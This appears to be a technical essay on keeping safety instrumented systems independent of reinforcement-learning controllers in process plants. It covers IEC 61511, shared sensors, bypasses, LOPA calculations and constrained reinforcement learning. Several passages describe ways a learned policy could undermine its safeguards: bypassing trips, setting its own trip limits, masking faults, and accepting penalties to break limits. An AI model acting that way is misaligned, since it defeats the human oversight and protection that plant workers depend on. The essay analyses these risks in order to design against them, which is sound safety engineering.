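Emerson, which makes control and safety systems, passes on a case from Marszal. At a refinery, one flow transmitter fed both the controller for oil flow through a fired heater and the low-flow trip. Some insulation fell off, the impulse lines froze and the reading stuck. When an operator later lowered the flow setpoint, the stuck reading was above it, so the controller kept closing the valve until no oil flowed. The trip used the same stuck reading, so it did nothing, and the heater overheated and exploded.

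The frozen transmitter became dangerous only when somebody changed the setpoint. An operator might do that once a shift, but the controller in the Trane trials chose new setpoints every five minutes. An analysis that justified a shared transmitter under the old controller may not hold for a policy that changes setpoints so often.

Plants still share sensors to save on instruments, wiring and piping. Len Laskowski, an engineer whom Emerson consulted, thinks a plant probably needs at least three transmitters before it considers sharing. The SIS can then trip when any two read high, and the control system can use the middle value, so both still work if one transmitter freezes. If the controller is a learned policy, the middle value has to be selected before the readings reach it. Three healthy transmitters nearly always agree in the training data, so a network that receives all three may learn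 to depend on just one, and nobody would notice until that one failed.

### A trained estimate in place of a sensor

Suppose engineers train a software sensor, like the one in Yokogawa's new CENTUM, to estimate the hottest temperature inside a reactor from wall temperatures and coolant flow, and connect it to the high-temperature trip. IEC 61511 treats any hardware or software that can harm a safety instrumented function as part of the safety instrumented system (SIS). The software sensor and every instrument that feeds it would therefore have to meet the SIS requirements.

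The network could also learn something false from its training data. Under the old controller, coolant flow was high when the reactor was hot, so the network may learn to treat high flow as a sign of heat. If a policy later cuts the coolant to save energy, the estimated temperature may fall just as the reactor heats up. The estimate would still look plausible, even though it was wrong, and no instrument would have failed.

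Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside a SIF only in rare cases. They list extra steps it would need, including data preparation, training and monitoring for drift, which existing functional safety standards do not cover. They also describe a design in which a supervisory component compares the AI's output with a safe range and can switch to a simple backup without AI. This check would catch an absurd temperature but not a plausible wrong one. It is safer to let the soft sensor trigger additional trips but never block one, and to keep a conventional sensor that can trip the reactor on its own, although this arrangement causes some extra false trips.

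IEC 61511 bars artificial intelligence only in programmable logic solvers that a plant selects based on their past use, for functions at safety integrity level (SIL) 2. SILs are bands of required reliability, from 1 (lowest) to 4. The 2003 edition already contained the same line, so its drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of today's learned controllers.

### The logic solver and its neighbours

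IEC allows a logic solver to run non-safety functions, but anything on it that can interfere with a SIF must meet the requirements of the highest SIL it can affect. A policy running on the logic solver, and every retrained version of it, would have to meet those requirements unless engineers could show that it cannot interfere with a SIF.

A policy is more likely to run in the same DCS controller as the ordinary interlocks, as the new CENTUM reportedly allows. Such controllers run their programs in a repeating cycle. If the policy's calculation takes too long, the interlocks may run late or not at all, unless the vendor has reserved time for them. A second controller on hot standby takes over when a circuit board fails, but it normally runs the same software and could stall on the same calculation. According to Kenexis, Marszal says that hot standby is not redundancy. Placing the interlocks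 for the policy's equipment in a different controller removes this particular weakness.

### The valve, the breaker and what drives them

To save money, some plants have the SIS close the control valve instead of giving it a separate valve. The SIS operates a solenoid, a small electric valve in the air line, which releases the air holding the control valve open. A spring then closes the control valve, whatever position the policy has chosen. This protects against a bad command, but not against a stuck valve, because the valve causing the overfilling is also the only means of stopping it. According to the Process Improvement Institute, this can happen if the valve seizes after standing fully open for most of its life, if someone leaves it in local manual control or clamps it for a test, or if a piece of scale jams it.

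A policy can change how likely the valve is to stick. If it holds the valve wide open for weeks, the valve may seize, and if it moves the valve every few seconds, the moving parts wear. IEC notes that a valve that moves often can have a different failure rate from one that stands still, so the failure data behind an earlier decision to share the valve may not apply once the policy controls it. The usual solution is a separate shutoff valve that the policy cannot move. Emerson suggests that the SIS might also act on the control valve for added reliability, though this adds complexity.

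For a pump or compressor, the equivalent is a breaker in the motor's power supply that only the SIS controls. The standard requires a reset after a trip, unless the safety specification provides otherwise, and a start command from the policy must not count as one. The standard also normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic solver.

Some SIS devices do not fail to a safe state when they lose air or power. For these devices, IEC requires the plant to detect the loss and raise an alarm, and it warns that one lost supply may disable several SIFs. Suppose a policy runs the site's air compressors and saves electricity by lowering the air pressure. A shutoff valve that needs air to close may then close too slowly, even though the policy has no data connection to the SIS. A policy that controls building cooling could also overheat the cabinet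 that holds the logic solver.

### Data links and write access

A safety instrumented system (SIS) usually sends its readings to the distributed control system (DCS) so that operators can see them on their normal screens. IEC permits this if neither the link nor the DCS can adversely affect a safety instrumented function. The strictest form is a one-way link, or data diode. Typically, the SIS side has only a light source and the DCS side has only a light detector, so no data can travel back to the SIS, whatever the software does.

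A one-way link does not prevent the policy from using the SIS transmitter's reading as an input. Learned controllers often take in many measurements, and this reading may be stored with the others in the plant database. If the policy comes to rely on it, the controller and the SIS share a sensor again. Engineers should therefore exclude SIS readings from the policy's inputs or analyse the transmitter as a shared device.

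Digital transmitters also accept commands, and IEC 61511 requires write protection on those in an SIS unless a safety review allows otherwise. If somebody changes the range of the vessel's second transmitter from 0–100% to 0–120%, a full vessel reads as 83%, and the trip at 90% never acts. A physical switch on the transmitter protects better than a password because nobody can reach it over the network.

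IEC requires that the operator interface be unable to change the SIS program, and Kenexis applies this to trip setpoints too. This is harder in a batch plant, where the safe limit can depend on the recipe. Marszal describes a process that needs a minimum flow of diluent to stop reactive ingredients from decomposing violently. The minimum varies by batch, so Marszal suggests that the SIS store its own copy of the recipes and check the value the DCS sends against it.

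Policies like those of Brandner and Lucia set the numbers in a recipe. If the trip limit depends on those numbers, the policy sets its own trip limit. The safety instrumented system should instead hold a short list of approved limits, and a person should choose the one for each batch.

### Bypasses

A bypass deliberately disables a safety function, normally temporarily, for example while a technician tests a transmitter. IEC requires plants to protect bypass controls from unauthorised use, alert the operator, set a maximum duration for repair or testing, and keep the process safe by other means in the meantime. The 2003 edition warned that if operators select bypasses in the ordinary control system, that system may become safety related.

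Kenexis describes a three-step exchange for bypass commands sent from the DCS. The DCS sends the request, the SIS repeats it back, and the DCS confirms. This guards against a flipped bit in a computer's memory, which might otherwise bypass a trip unnoticed. It does not guard against a policy that has access to the bypass command and wrongly requests a bypass, because the policy would also confirm the request. A key switch can prevent this if requests have no effect until a person turns the key. Kenexis typically recommends one, wired directly to the SIS and labelled "Bypass Enable".

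Some bypasses are automatic. A low-flow trip protects a pump, but the flow is always low before the pump starts, so the trip would block every start. Operators used to bypass it by hand and sometimes forgot to restore it. Kenexis prefers logic that suspends the trip during a start, restores it once the flow is steady, and stops the pump if no flow appears within 30 or 40 seconds. With this logic, the trip is suspended every time a policy like the one in the Trane trials starts a pump. Engineers can use a control outside the policy to limit the number of starts per hour.

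During a longer bypass, operators could switch the plant to its fallback controller, which is sensible if the fallback is a well-tested control loop. If the fallback is manual control by an operator who has hardly moved the valves by hand for years, keeping the policy running within narrower limits may be safer.

### The workstation and the people

Engineers load the safety instrumented system's program from a workstation, usually a Windows PC. IEC requires that no failure of the workstation affect the safety instrumented functions, and notes that this may mean disconnecting it while the plant runs. According to Kenexis, many users of general-purpose controllers are shocked to learn of this requirement, and people often ignore it. Attackers have used such a workstation to reach a safety controller in the Middle East.

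A learned controller can cause this access route to be used more often. The networks in the Trane trials retrained every day. If a supplier loads new versions of a policy through a machine that can also program the SIS, each update is another chance to change a trip by mistake or let an intruder in. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guide, accepts a shared workstation with access protection but mentions separate workstations as an option. They are worth the cost if the policy changes often.

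The Association also recommends separate documents and test procedures for the two systems, and preferably separate design teams. A learned controller is another reason to separate the teams. Engineers may relax its limits to improve performance, as happened in the Trane trials, and the people who do so should not also choose the trip setpoints.

Plants normally put modifications through a formal review called management of change. E2G points out that raising an alarm setpoint can undermine the design of a SIF even when nobody has changed the SIS. A policy that picks new setpoints every five minutes makes up to 288 changes a day, far too many to review one by one. Engineers can instead review a permitted range once, have the DCS enforce it, and treat any widening of the range as a new modification.

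### Faults that a policy hides

In the Trane trials, the controller compensated well when two sensors disagreed. A controller that does this can keep maintenance staff from finding the fault.

Suppose deposits slowly build up on a reactor's cooling coil. A PID controller opens the coolant valve further to hold the temperature, and an engineer can see the valve go from 40% to 70% open over several months. A policy that also controls the coolant temperature and the feed rate may spread the correction over all three, so that none of them looks unusual. The reactor temperature stays on target until a more reactive batch arrives. The plant then has too little cooling in reserve, and the temperature rises to the trip point, placing a demand on the SIS that earlier maintenance could have prevented.

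Engineers can keep such faults visible by recording how far the policy's actions drift from what a fixed reference controller would do in the same conditions. Myklebust and colleagues propose a separate component that monitors an AI's inputs and outputs and reports to a human supervisor. That component would also suit this task.

Masking can also hide faults in the SIS's own instruments. Plants can set an alarm for when the SIS and DCS readings of the same quantity disagree, a function Kenexis discusses. The alarm has to compare the raw readings, because if a trained model first corrects the DCS reading to agree with the SIS transmitter, the two will match even when the transmitter has drifted. Technicians still have to calibrate the transmitter and separately test the whole SIF, because an accurate reading does not prove that the shutoff valve will close.

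### One platform or two

Suppliers increasingly sell control and safety systems as one package. The 61508 Association describes a range of designs. An air-gapped design has no connection between the two systems, while an interfaced design joins them with a simple data link. An integrated design keeps separate logic solvers but puts them on a shared network, often with one workstation. A common design runs control and safety in the same logic solver. The Association calls the air gap a legacy concept and says that integrated systems are increasingly prevalent, while common ones are still few.

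Closer integration can cut costs, since plants buy fewer instruments and run less cable, and it may also improve safety. Operators get one set of screens, and better diagnostics can reveal a failed part before it is needed. Emerson's *Bypass and Override Management* describes built-in timers that warn of a bypass or remove it automatically, and a history of every bypass. With separate systems, engineers may have to build these functions themselves. Sharing three transmitters and requiring two to agree also reduces false trips, and so avoids some of the hazards of shutting down and restarting.

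Critics reply that integration creates new ways for one mistake to affect both systems. The Association acknowledges that integration increases cyber risk, and that the same person or team may end up engineering and maintaining both systems. Marszal sees virtually no reason to combine control and safety in one system because, as Kenexis explains, the plant would then need formal approval for every setpoint change. Laskowski concedes on Emerson's own site that a design is much easier to analyse and defend when the layers are separate.

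Most of the benefits of integrating control and safety do not require a shared processor. An integrated design can provide common screens, diagnostics and bypass records while the safety instrumented system (SIS) keeps its own logic solver, sensors and valves. This is a reasonable choice for a plant with a learned controller, provided that the policy cannot write to the SIS. A common design, which runs control and safety on one processor, is much harder to justify because the software that changes most often would share that processor with the safety trips.

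### Which safeguards survive which faults

The table shows how these points apply to the solvent vessel if the policy reads the first level transmitter, moves the feed valve and runs in the same DCS controller as the ordinary interlocks and limits. "Yes" means that the safeguard can stop an overfill despite the fault, though it may fail for other reasons.

| Safeguard | Policy chooses a bad action | Policy's transmitter freezes | Feed valve sticks open | DCS controller crashes |
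|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits learned in training | No | No | No | No |
| Software check on each action, in the same controller | Yes, if its rules cover the case | No | No | No |
| Operating limits in the DCS | Only if the action is outside the limits | No | No | No |
| DCS interlock at 85%, using the same transmitter and valve | Yes | No | No | No |
| DCS alarm at 80% and operator response | Yes, if the operator acts in time | No | Yes, if the operator stops the pump | No |
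| SIF that shares the policy's transmitter but has its own valve | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SIF with its own transmitter that closes the policy's valve | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SIF with its own transmitter, logic solver and valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same separate SIF, if the policy can bypass it | Only when not bypassed | Only when not bypassed | Only when not bypassed | Only when not bypassed |
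| Relief valve and dike | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |

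## How much protection independence buys, in numbers

Even a fully separate safeguard can fail, so companies also estimate how often an accident would happen despite all the safeguards. Process plants usually do this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). AIChE traces the method to a 1997 conference on process risk, where participants agreed that it should be described in a book, which appeared in 2001. The arithmetic is simple enough to do in a meeting, and engineers can use it to estimate roughly how much risk they add by sharing a transmitter, running closer to a limit or trusting a controller too much.

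### Multiplying the layers

LOPA takes one accident scenario at a time. Analysts estimate how often something starts the scenario, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it:

accidents per year = starting events per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The PFD, or probability of failure on demand, is the chance that a layer does not work when it is needed. Slides from Purdue University show the calculation as a simplified event tree, in which the accident occurs only on the branch where every layer fails. Multiplying the layers' PFDs gives the chance that they all fail only if the layers are independent. Two layers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred only if the second is no more likely to fail when the first has.

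In E2G's solvent tank example, an operator forgets to stop a transfer about 0.1 times a year. The high-level alarm, together with the operator's response, has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, so the level gets past the alarm 0.01 times a year. The company tolerates 0.0001 overfills a year, or one in 10,000 years. The safety instrumented function (SIF) therefore has to reduce the frequency by another factor of 100, which requires a PFD of 0.01.

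IEC sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels:

| SIL | PFD, if demands are rare | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

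E2G assigns its safety instrumented function a safety integrity level (SIL) of 2. Strictly, a risk reduction factor of exactly 100 is SIL 1, but rounding up is sensible when the inputs are accurate only to the nearest factor of ten. IEC tells companies to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because few plants can sustain that level of reliability for decades.

The hard part is finding all the starting events. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, cites a review of real analyses in which the analysts had missed some of these events. The analysts may therefore have underestimated how often their safeguards would have to act. Chambers (2020) warns that a common way of carrying results from a hazard study into layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is also likely to underestimate the risk reduction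 a plant needs. Suppose three causes each lead to 0.00005 overfills a year. Each meets a target of 0.0001 on its own, but their total of 0.00015 exceeds it.

Chambers recommends drawing a demand tree. Analysts write the accident at the top of a page and keep asking how it could happen, ignoring all safeguards at first and covering startup, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. With a learned controller, the tree needs new branches, such as a wrong action in unfamiliar conditions, a faulty new version of the policy, or a limit entered in the wrong units.

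The fuel storage guidance estimates human error by multiplying the number of times people do a task each year by the chance of a mistake. A weekly task with a 1% chance of error goes wrong 0.52 times a year. A policy that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. To start an accident no more than 0.1 times a year, it can make only about one dangerous decision in a million. The comparison is rough, because one bad setpoint often does no harm unless the next few are bad too. Still, a test of a few thousand decisions is far too short to show that dangerous decisions are that rare.

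### Where a PFD comes from

A SIF's PFD depends on how often hidden faults occur and how long they last before a test reveals them. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing detects automatically, and T the time between tests. The chance of such a failure during one interval is about λT. If it happens at a random moment, the SIF is out of action for half the interval on average. The fraction of time for which the SIF would not respond is therefore

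PFD ≈ λT/2

If λ is 0.01 per year and the plant tests once a year, the PFD is 0.005, in the middle of the SIL 2 range. If the plant tests every two years, the PFD doubles to 0.01 and the SIF drops to SIL 1. For a complete SIF, engineers add the PFDs of the sensor, the logic solver and the valve.

Passing one test is weak evidence that a component's failure rate λ is low. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a component that fails twice in a million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before its first failure. In a plant with 25 such components, technicians should expect to find a failed one roughly every two years.

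The formula also leaves out the time when the SIF is known to be out of service. Lundteigen and Rausand compare repair methods for a pair of devices, either of which can trip the plant. Hidden failures alone give the pair a PFD of about 0.000026. If technicians disconnect both devices for a month whenever one needs repair, and the plant keeps running without protection, the PFD rises to about 0.0015, nearly 60 times higher.

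Fitting a second device looks like a very good bargain on paper. If each has a PFD of 0.005 and they fail independently, the pair has a PFD of about 0.000033, which is 150 times better. In practice, some faults disable both devices at once. The beta-factor model assigns a fraction β of each device's failures to such common causes. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives a convenient form for two devices:

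PFD(pair) ≈ (4/3) × PFD(single)² + β × PFD(single)

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers both devices failing from a shared cause. With β at 6%, the pair's PFD is about 0.00033, only 15 times lower than a single device's. With β at 15%, it is about 0.00078, or six times lower. Adding more devices barely reduces the second term. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three devices, any two of which can trip the plant, common causes account for about 87% of the PFD when β is 10%.

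For years, engineers in the oil industry based their β values mostly on expert judgement and nuclear data. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff. They suggest a β of 15% for process transmitters and 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 6% and 5% in an industry handbook. They conclude that earlier predictions for duplicated safety equipment may have been too optimistic. The results varied a lot between installations, and some sites had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, so a plant should adjust the average to its own conditions. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values using a much larger dataset.

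### The price of a shared transmitter

Suppose that dangerous failures of the control system threaten to overfill the vessel 0.1 times a year, and leave the alarm and the relief valve out of the calculation. A fully separate SIF with a PFD of 0.005 then gives

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year

or one in 2,000 years. Now let the SIF use the controller's level transmitter, and let that transmitter cause 0.02 of the 0.1 yearly failures. Those failures disable the SIF too, so all of them become accidents. The SIF still protects against the other 0.08:

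0.02 + 0.08 × 0.005 = 0.0204 accidents a year

That is one in 49 years, about forty times more often. Improving the rest of the SIF barely helps, since cutting its PFD to 0.0005 would only lower the total to 0.02004. Under the fuel storage guidance, a layer that shares a sensor, a valve or an operator with the starting event gets no credit of its own. Analysts can give partial credit in a more detailed analysis, but they have to examine how each shared part can fail.

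A second transmitter of the same model removes most of the problem. If 15% of the control transmitter's failures also disabled the SIF's transmitter, 0.003 failures a year would get past both, and the total would be about 0.0035. That is a sixth of the figure for a shared transmitter but seven times the figure for full independence. The 15% is only a guess here, because Hauge and colleagues studied groups of safety devices rather than pairs of one control device and one safety device. IEC's 2003 edition raises the same concern about similar equipment in the two systems, and tells analysts to revisit the required SIL once they know what the company will install.

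### Running closer to the trip

The accident frequency also rises in proportion to the number of demands. Suppose the company tolerates 0.0005 accidents a year, and the separate SIF just meets that limit at 0.1 demands a year. If a policy then runs the vessel closer to the trip and demands rise to one a year, the SIF needs a PFD of 0.0005 to stay within the limit. That raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3, and the company would probably need extra valves, more frequent tests or both.

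Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) stops working above about one demand a year. Lundteigen and Rausand use the PFD only for safety instrumented functions (SIFs) that are independent of the control system and face less than one demand a year. Suppose the original SIF, with a PFD of 0.005, faces ten demands a year. Multiplying gives 0.05 accidents a year. But the SIF develops a hidden failure only 0.01 times a year, and the next demand, about five weeks later on average, turns that failure into an accident. The accident rate therefore can't go much above 0.01 a year. The yearly test hardly helps at this demand rate, because a demand usually comes before the test.

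Engineers then judge the SIF by how often it fails, so they use the last column of the table and cannot take credit for frequent testing. A failure rate of 0.01 a year is about 0.0000011 an hour, which is only SIL 1, although the same hardware was SIL 2 when demands were rare.

The argument on the other side is that a good policy holds the plant steadier than people or older controllers do, and a steadier plant reaches its trips less often. Both effects can be large. If the level wanders randomly around its setpoint in a bell-curve pattern, a standard result called Rice's formula gives

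demands per year = N × exp(−d²/2σ²)

where N is the number of times a year the level rises through its setpoint, d is the distance from setpoint to trip, and σ is the standard deviation of the level. Let the level rise through the setpoint once an hour, so that N is 8,760, and let σ be 6.3 percentage points. With the setpoint at 60% and the trip at 90%, there are about 0.1 demands a year. Raising the setpoint to just 63.2% brings that to one a year. On the other hand, if the policy halves σ, the setpoint can go up to 75% with no increase in demands.

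Steadier control therefore lets a company run with a smaller margin for ordinary fluctuations, but it does not slow the rise in level after the feed valve jams open. A setpoint of 75% still leaves operators half as long to stop the pump, so some faults that they used to catch become demands on the interlock.

A policy can also invalidate a risk analysis without prompting anyone to redo it. The fuel storage guidance gives the example of a tank whose level is normally so low that a typical delivery could not overfill it. Analysts may therefore reduce the estimated accident frequency, say by a factor of ten. If a policy later learns to keep the tank fuller, the real frequency could be ten times the reduced estimate. The guidance warns that such operating practices can change during normal operation without going through management of change.

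Counting the demands on each SIF before and after the change would settle the argument for a given plant. IEC already requires companies to record the demand rate they assumed and compare it with experience, so a plant with a learned controller should have both numbers. None of the companies behind the deployments described earlier has published them.

Demands are also too rare to give a quick answer. At 0.1 a year, a plant has more than a one-in-three chance of having none in ten years. Engineers can learn faster from milder events, such as the level passing the alarm at 80% or the interlock at 85%, and from alternating the policy with the old controller, as in the Trane trials. They should record what caused each event and how long the level took to reach that point, because a large drop in harmless swings could otherwise hide a small rise in fast faults.

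### How much credit ordinary control can get

Analysts can't avoid these problems by assuming that the controller almost never fails. Under clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour unless the company has built the control system to the safety standard. That rate is about one failure in 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year.

According to Kenexis, this sentence draws more complaints than any other in the standard, and Marszal largely agrees with the complaints. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, which is more than plants actually see. But the limit is also the point where SIL 1 begins for a function that works continuously, so a company that claims a better figure is claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to design, test and document it as one. Marszal adds that companies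 often change ordinary control loops without formal review, and that somebody may leave a loop in manual, so human mistakes add to equipment failures.

A failure rate of 0.1 a year may be too low for a learned controller. Companies chose the figure as a generic assumption for all control loops, without deriving it from how policies behave. According to the fuel storage guidance, sensors and valves typically contribute most to a control system's failure rate, and a real system may be worse than the limit. A policy depends on the same sensors and valves as the controller it replaces, so its wrong decisions add to their failures. An analyst who enters 0.1 out of habit is assuming that those decisions add almost nothing to the failure rate.

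IEC 61511 also limits how much ordinary control can count as protection. Under clause 9.3.2, a layer in the ordinary control system can reduce risk by a factor of ten at most (the 2003 edition said "below 10"). Clause 9.3.4 limits the number of such layers. Kenexis explains that if a control failure starts the accident, only one layer in the DCS may count. If the cause lies elsewhere, such as a pump that breaks down, two may count. Suppose the vessel's DCS checks each of the policy's actions, sounds an alarm at 80% and has an interlock at 85%. If a control failure starts the accident, the three together can count for a factor of ten at most, not the 1,000 that a factor of ten for each would give.

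Marszal bases this on fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident. Two safeguards that share only a processor can still reduce risk by a factor of 100 together. They cannot reach 1,000, because the processor alone fails too often. Even the factor of 100 requires separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves, which the vessel's interlock lacks. According to the fuel storage guidance, some companies have a stricter policy and never credit more than one function in the same controller.

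### What four fault-free years prove

Under the fuel storage guidance, years of trouble-free operation of a supplier's policy do not justify going below the limit, even where the records look better, unless the company has designed and operated the whole system to the safety standard. Simple statistics also show that the records so far are much too short to justify it.

If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives λt ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence

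λ ≤ 3/t

Statisticians call this the rule of three. ENEOS reports roughly four years of continuous service, or about 35,000 hours. The bound is therefore 0.00009 failures an hour, or about 0.75 a year. A controller that failed dangerously every 16 months on average would still have one chance in twenty of running four years without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but the record is not enough to establish that.

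A reinforcement learning controller would have to run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a fault to support the limit of 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. One dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. Conventional control builds up experience faster because a plant with 100 loops, mostly made of similar parts, accumulates 300,000 loop-hours in about four months. A supplier could combine one year of records from 34 plants, but only if they all ran the same policy under similar conditions. If engineers retrain the policy, they can't simply add the old hours to the new ones.

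The plant also has to count it as a policy failure when an operator takes over in time to prevent an accident or a limit in the DCS blocks a bad setpoint. A record of only accidents and lost production measures the performance of the whole plant, including its safeguards, rather than that of the policy alone.

Assuming that failures occur randomly at a constant rate also makes a learned controller look more reliable than it is. A transmitter wears out at an unpredictable moment, but a policy that mishandles a certain feed composition will probably do so whenever that composition arrives. IEC calls such failures systematic and accepts that companies usually cannot quantify them. Four years of operation without that feed provide no evidence of how the policy would handle it. Tests that deliberately create rare conditions can provide some of the missing evidence, and some researchers derive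 statistical certificates from them.

A cautious analyst could use the upper bound of 0.75 failures a year directly in the LOPA. To keep accidents at 0.0005 a year, the SIF would need a PFD of about 0.0007, which is SIL 3. If the DCS also had an interlock with its own transmitter, input and output cards, and valve, the analyst could credit it with reducing risk by a factor of ten. The SIF's PFD could then be as high as about 0.007, which is SIL 2.

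## Training and testing a policy to respect limits

Engineers can train a policy to stay within limits, which reduces demands on the interlocks and the SIS. They can also look for its failures in a simulator before release, so they do not have to wait for years of service records to learn how often it goes wrong.

### A penalty sets a price

The usual way to teach a policy to respect a limit is to subtract points from its reward whenever it breaks the limit. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a simplified simulation of a submarine reactor's cooling loop after the loss of a coolant pump, with eight heaters representing the reactor. At each step, the policy earns one point for every heater that is on, minus a fixed penalty if the temperature has reached the limit.

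As an invented example, suppose each running heater earns 1 point a step, the penalty for overheating the loop is 4 points a step, and the loop stays below its limit with up to five of its eight heaters on. Running all eight would earn 8 − 4 = 4 points a step, so the best policy runs five and earns 5. If a heat exchanger then fouls and the loop stays below its limit with at most three heaters on, respecting the limit earns only 3 points a step, while running all eight still earns 4. The best policy then runs all eight heaters and overheats the loop for as long as the fault lasts.

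Raising the penalty leaves the same problem for rarer events. With a penalty of 20, constant overheating lowers the total reward. But if turning on one more heater adds 1 point and brings a 1% chance per step of crossing the limit, the average penalty is only 0.2, so the best policy still turns it on.

Sometimes no penalty has the right size. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. With a penalty of weight w, the task becomes to minimise cos x + w·sin x. No weight gives 30° as the answer to this new task. Any w below 1 gives 90°, which breaks the limit, and any w above 1 gives 0°, which is needlessly cautious.

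Ramirez and colleagues also object that lowering a penalty relaxes a requirement but can look like routine tuning. A plant would probably use its management of change process to raise a written limit from 80% to 82%, but might not do so to lower a penalty from 20 to 15 in a training file, even though this could have the same effect on the vessel.

### Writing the limit into the problem

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit separate from the reward. Its standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out as follows:

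maximise the average of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

subject to the average of c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … being at most d

Here r is the reward at each step, c is a separately measured cost, and the averages are taken over everything that might happen under the policy. For the solvent vessel, the cost could be 1 for each minute above 80%. If we ignore the discount factor γ, the limit d might be 10 minutes a day.

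The Lagrangian method solves this problem with a penalty that training adjusts. Its size, λ, is the price of one minute above 80%.

1. Start with λ at zero.
2. Run the current policy in the simulator many times, and average the reward and the cost.
3. Change the policy a little to raise reward − λ × cost.
4. Replace λ with λ + η × (average cost − d), or with zero if that is negative, and go back to step 2.

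The step size η determines how fast λ changes. Suppose η is 0.1 and the first policy spends 30 minutes a day above 80%. Then λ rises by 0.1 × (30 − 10) = 2. If the next policy spends 18 minutes there, λ rises by another 0.8. λ stops rising when the average reaches the 10-minute limit, and falls if the average drops below it.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this update works like the integral term of a PID controller. The multiplier λ keeps growing while the policy is over the limit and is still high after the policy has come back within it, so training tends to swing between too many violations and too much caution. They damped the swings by adding proportional and derivative terms. Researchers are still working on the problem, in papers such as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise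 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break limits while λ is still adapting, and cautions against confusing the method with a hard safety filter.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. At each update it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change that raises the reward most, provided that the predicted cost stays at or below d and that the new policy differs from the old one by no more than a set amount, δ. The second condition is there because the estimates are reliable only near the old policy. Achiam and colleagues proved that after such an update

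cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action could change the expected cost in any single state.

The bound is weak for a long-running process. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 × ε. If each step above the limit counts as 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100. An ε of 0.1 would allow an overshoot of 140, so every policy would satisfy the bound. A stricter version of the update guarantees that the policy meets the limit, but Achiam and colleagues found that its steps would be too small to be practical.

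*SB-TRPO* (2025) compares the two methods on seven simulated robot tasks. Policies trained with a Lagrangian method stayed fully safe between 45% and 86% of the time, depending on the task. CPO policies did so between 77% and 100% of the time, but their average reward was negative on five of the seven tasks, so they seem to have stayed safe partly by not doing the tasks.

### What a limit on the average allows

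A policy that keeps the vessel above 80% for 10 minutes every day satisfies the constraint. So does one that never exceeds 80% for 99 days and then stays above it for 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, on the hundredth, because both average 10 minutes a day. The constraint also counts a minute at 81% the same as a minute at 89%, unless the designers give higher levels more weight.

Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, where the policy satisfies its limits on average, from hard safety, where it satisfies them at every step. They also distinguish safety during training, while the policy is still exploring, from safety in service. Chemical plants typically need hard safety in both phases, but standard constrained methods mostly provide statistical safety for the finished policy. Training in a simulator makes exploration harmless. The controller in the Trane trials explored on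 real chillers, so its limits had to work from the first day.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) limits the total cost of every run instead of the average, which would rule out the 17-hour excursion. The policy receives its remaining budget as an extra input, so it can learn to be more careful as the budget runs down. In theory, exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. Computation requires a finite number, so Sootla and colleagues substitute a large one, which turns the limit back into an ordinary penalty.

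Another approach is to limit the probability of a violation. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, place such chance constraints between soft penalties and hard limits. A chance constraint might require the level to stay below 80% throughout a batch with a probability of 99%. This is stricter than requiring 99% at each step. If a batch has 30 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation, about 26% of batches will break the limit at least once.

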